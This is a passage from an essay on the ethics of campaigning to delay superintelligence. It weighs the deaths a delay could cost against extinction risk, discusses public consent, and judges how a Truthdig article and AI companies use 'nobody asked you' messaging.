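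A better answer is to seek a narrower ban, as the Future of Life Institute does in wanting to prohibit superintelligence rather than all AI. Doctors could keep the tools they have, and the patient would lose only the treatments that only superintelligence could find in time.

The case for delaying superintelligence depends heavily on the size of the extinction risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million deaths it could have prevented. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may well think a year of safety research could achieve that, but someone who puts it at one in a million can't, and would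 think campaigners were sacrificing six million people to a principle.

This calculation doesn't include consent. If the risk is high, campaigners can justify a delay without appealing to consent. If the risk is tiny, they have to justify it almost entirely by the lack of consent, and the patient can object that she didn't consent to the delay either.

Consent matters most when people can't agree on the size of the risk, because someone still has to decide, and neither the companies nor the campaigners have the right to decide alone. People also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system. Cross would probably see this as the usual bias towards the status quo. The case for waiting is good when a mistake would be permanent, but it applies only to systems that could plausibly cause a permanent disaster, and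 most AI products could not.

### Informing people or exploiting a reaction

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* is almost purely a consent message. It accuses AI companies of releasing their systems "without our permission or consent", and it mixes useful facts with weaker material.

In 2016 Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board. According to Truthdig, that never happened. Readers can check this, and it bears directly on whether the public had a say, so it is useful even to someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe.

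Other parts of the article rely more on the reader's anger. It presents Amodei's 25% as the chance that AI "might kill everyone", although his estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which could fall short of extinction. It also says the public would probably end the whole project if it came to a vote. Its evidence for this includes a survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but many people are concerned about things they don't want to ban. The article doesn't mention anything readers might lose if the research stopped, which leaves them in Margolis's "better safe than sorry" box.

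"Nobody asked you" is informative when the listener could reasonably have assumed that somebody had. A person who believes that a public agency approves powerful AI systems, as one approves new drugs, learns something important if she hears that no agency does this where she lives. On its own, "nobody asked you" is much less informative, because it is also true of other risks, such as the traffic outside her house. An honest speaker would say which decision the public should have had a part in, and which safeguards exist for traffic or power stations but not for AI.

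Campaigners also mislead people when they use the lack of consent as evidence that the danger is large, because a company can impose a tiny risk without asking and people can vote for an enormous one. If a campaigner expects listeners to hear "they never asked you" and conclude "so it must be deadly", the campaigner is exploiting their reaction, even if every word of the message is true.

Companies can exploit the same confusion in the other direction by answering a complaint about extinction with "Millions of people choose our product every day." That may be an accurate answer to a complaint about chatbots, but people who choose to get help with an email have not given permission to risk everyone's life.
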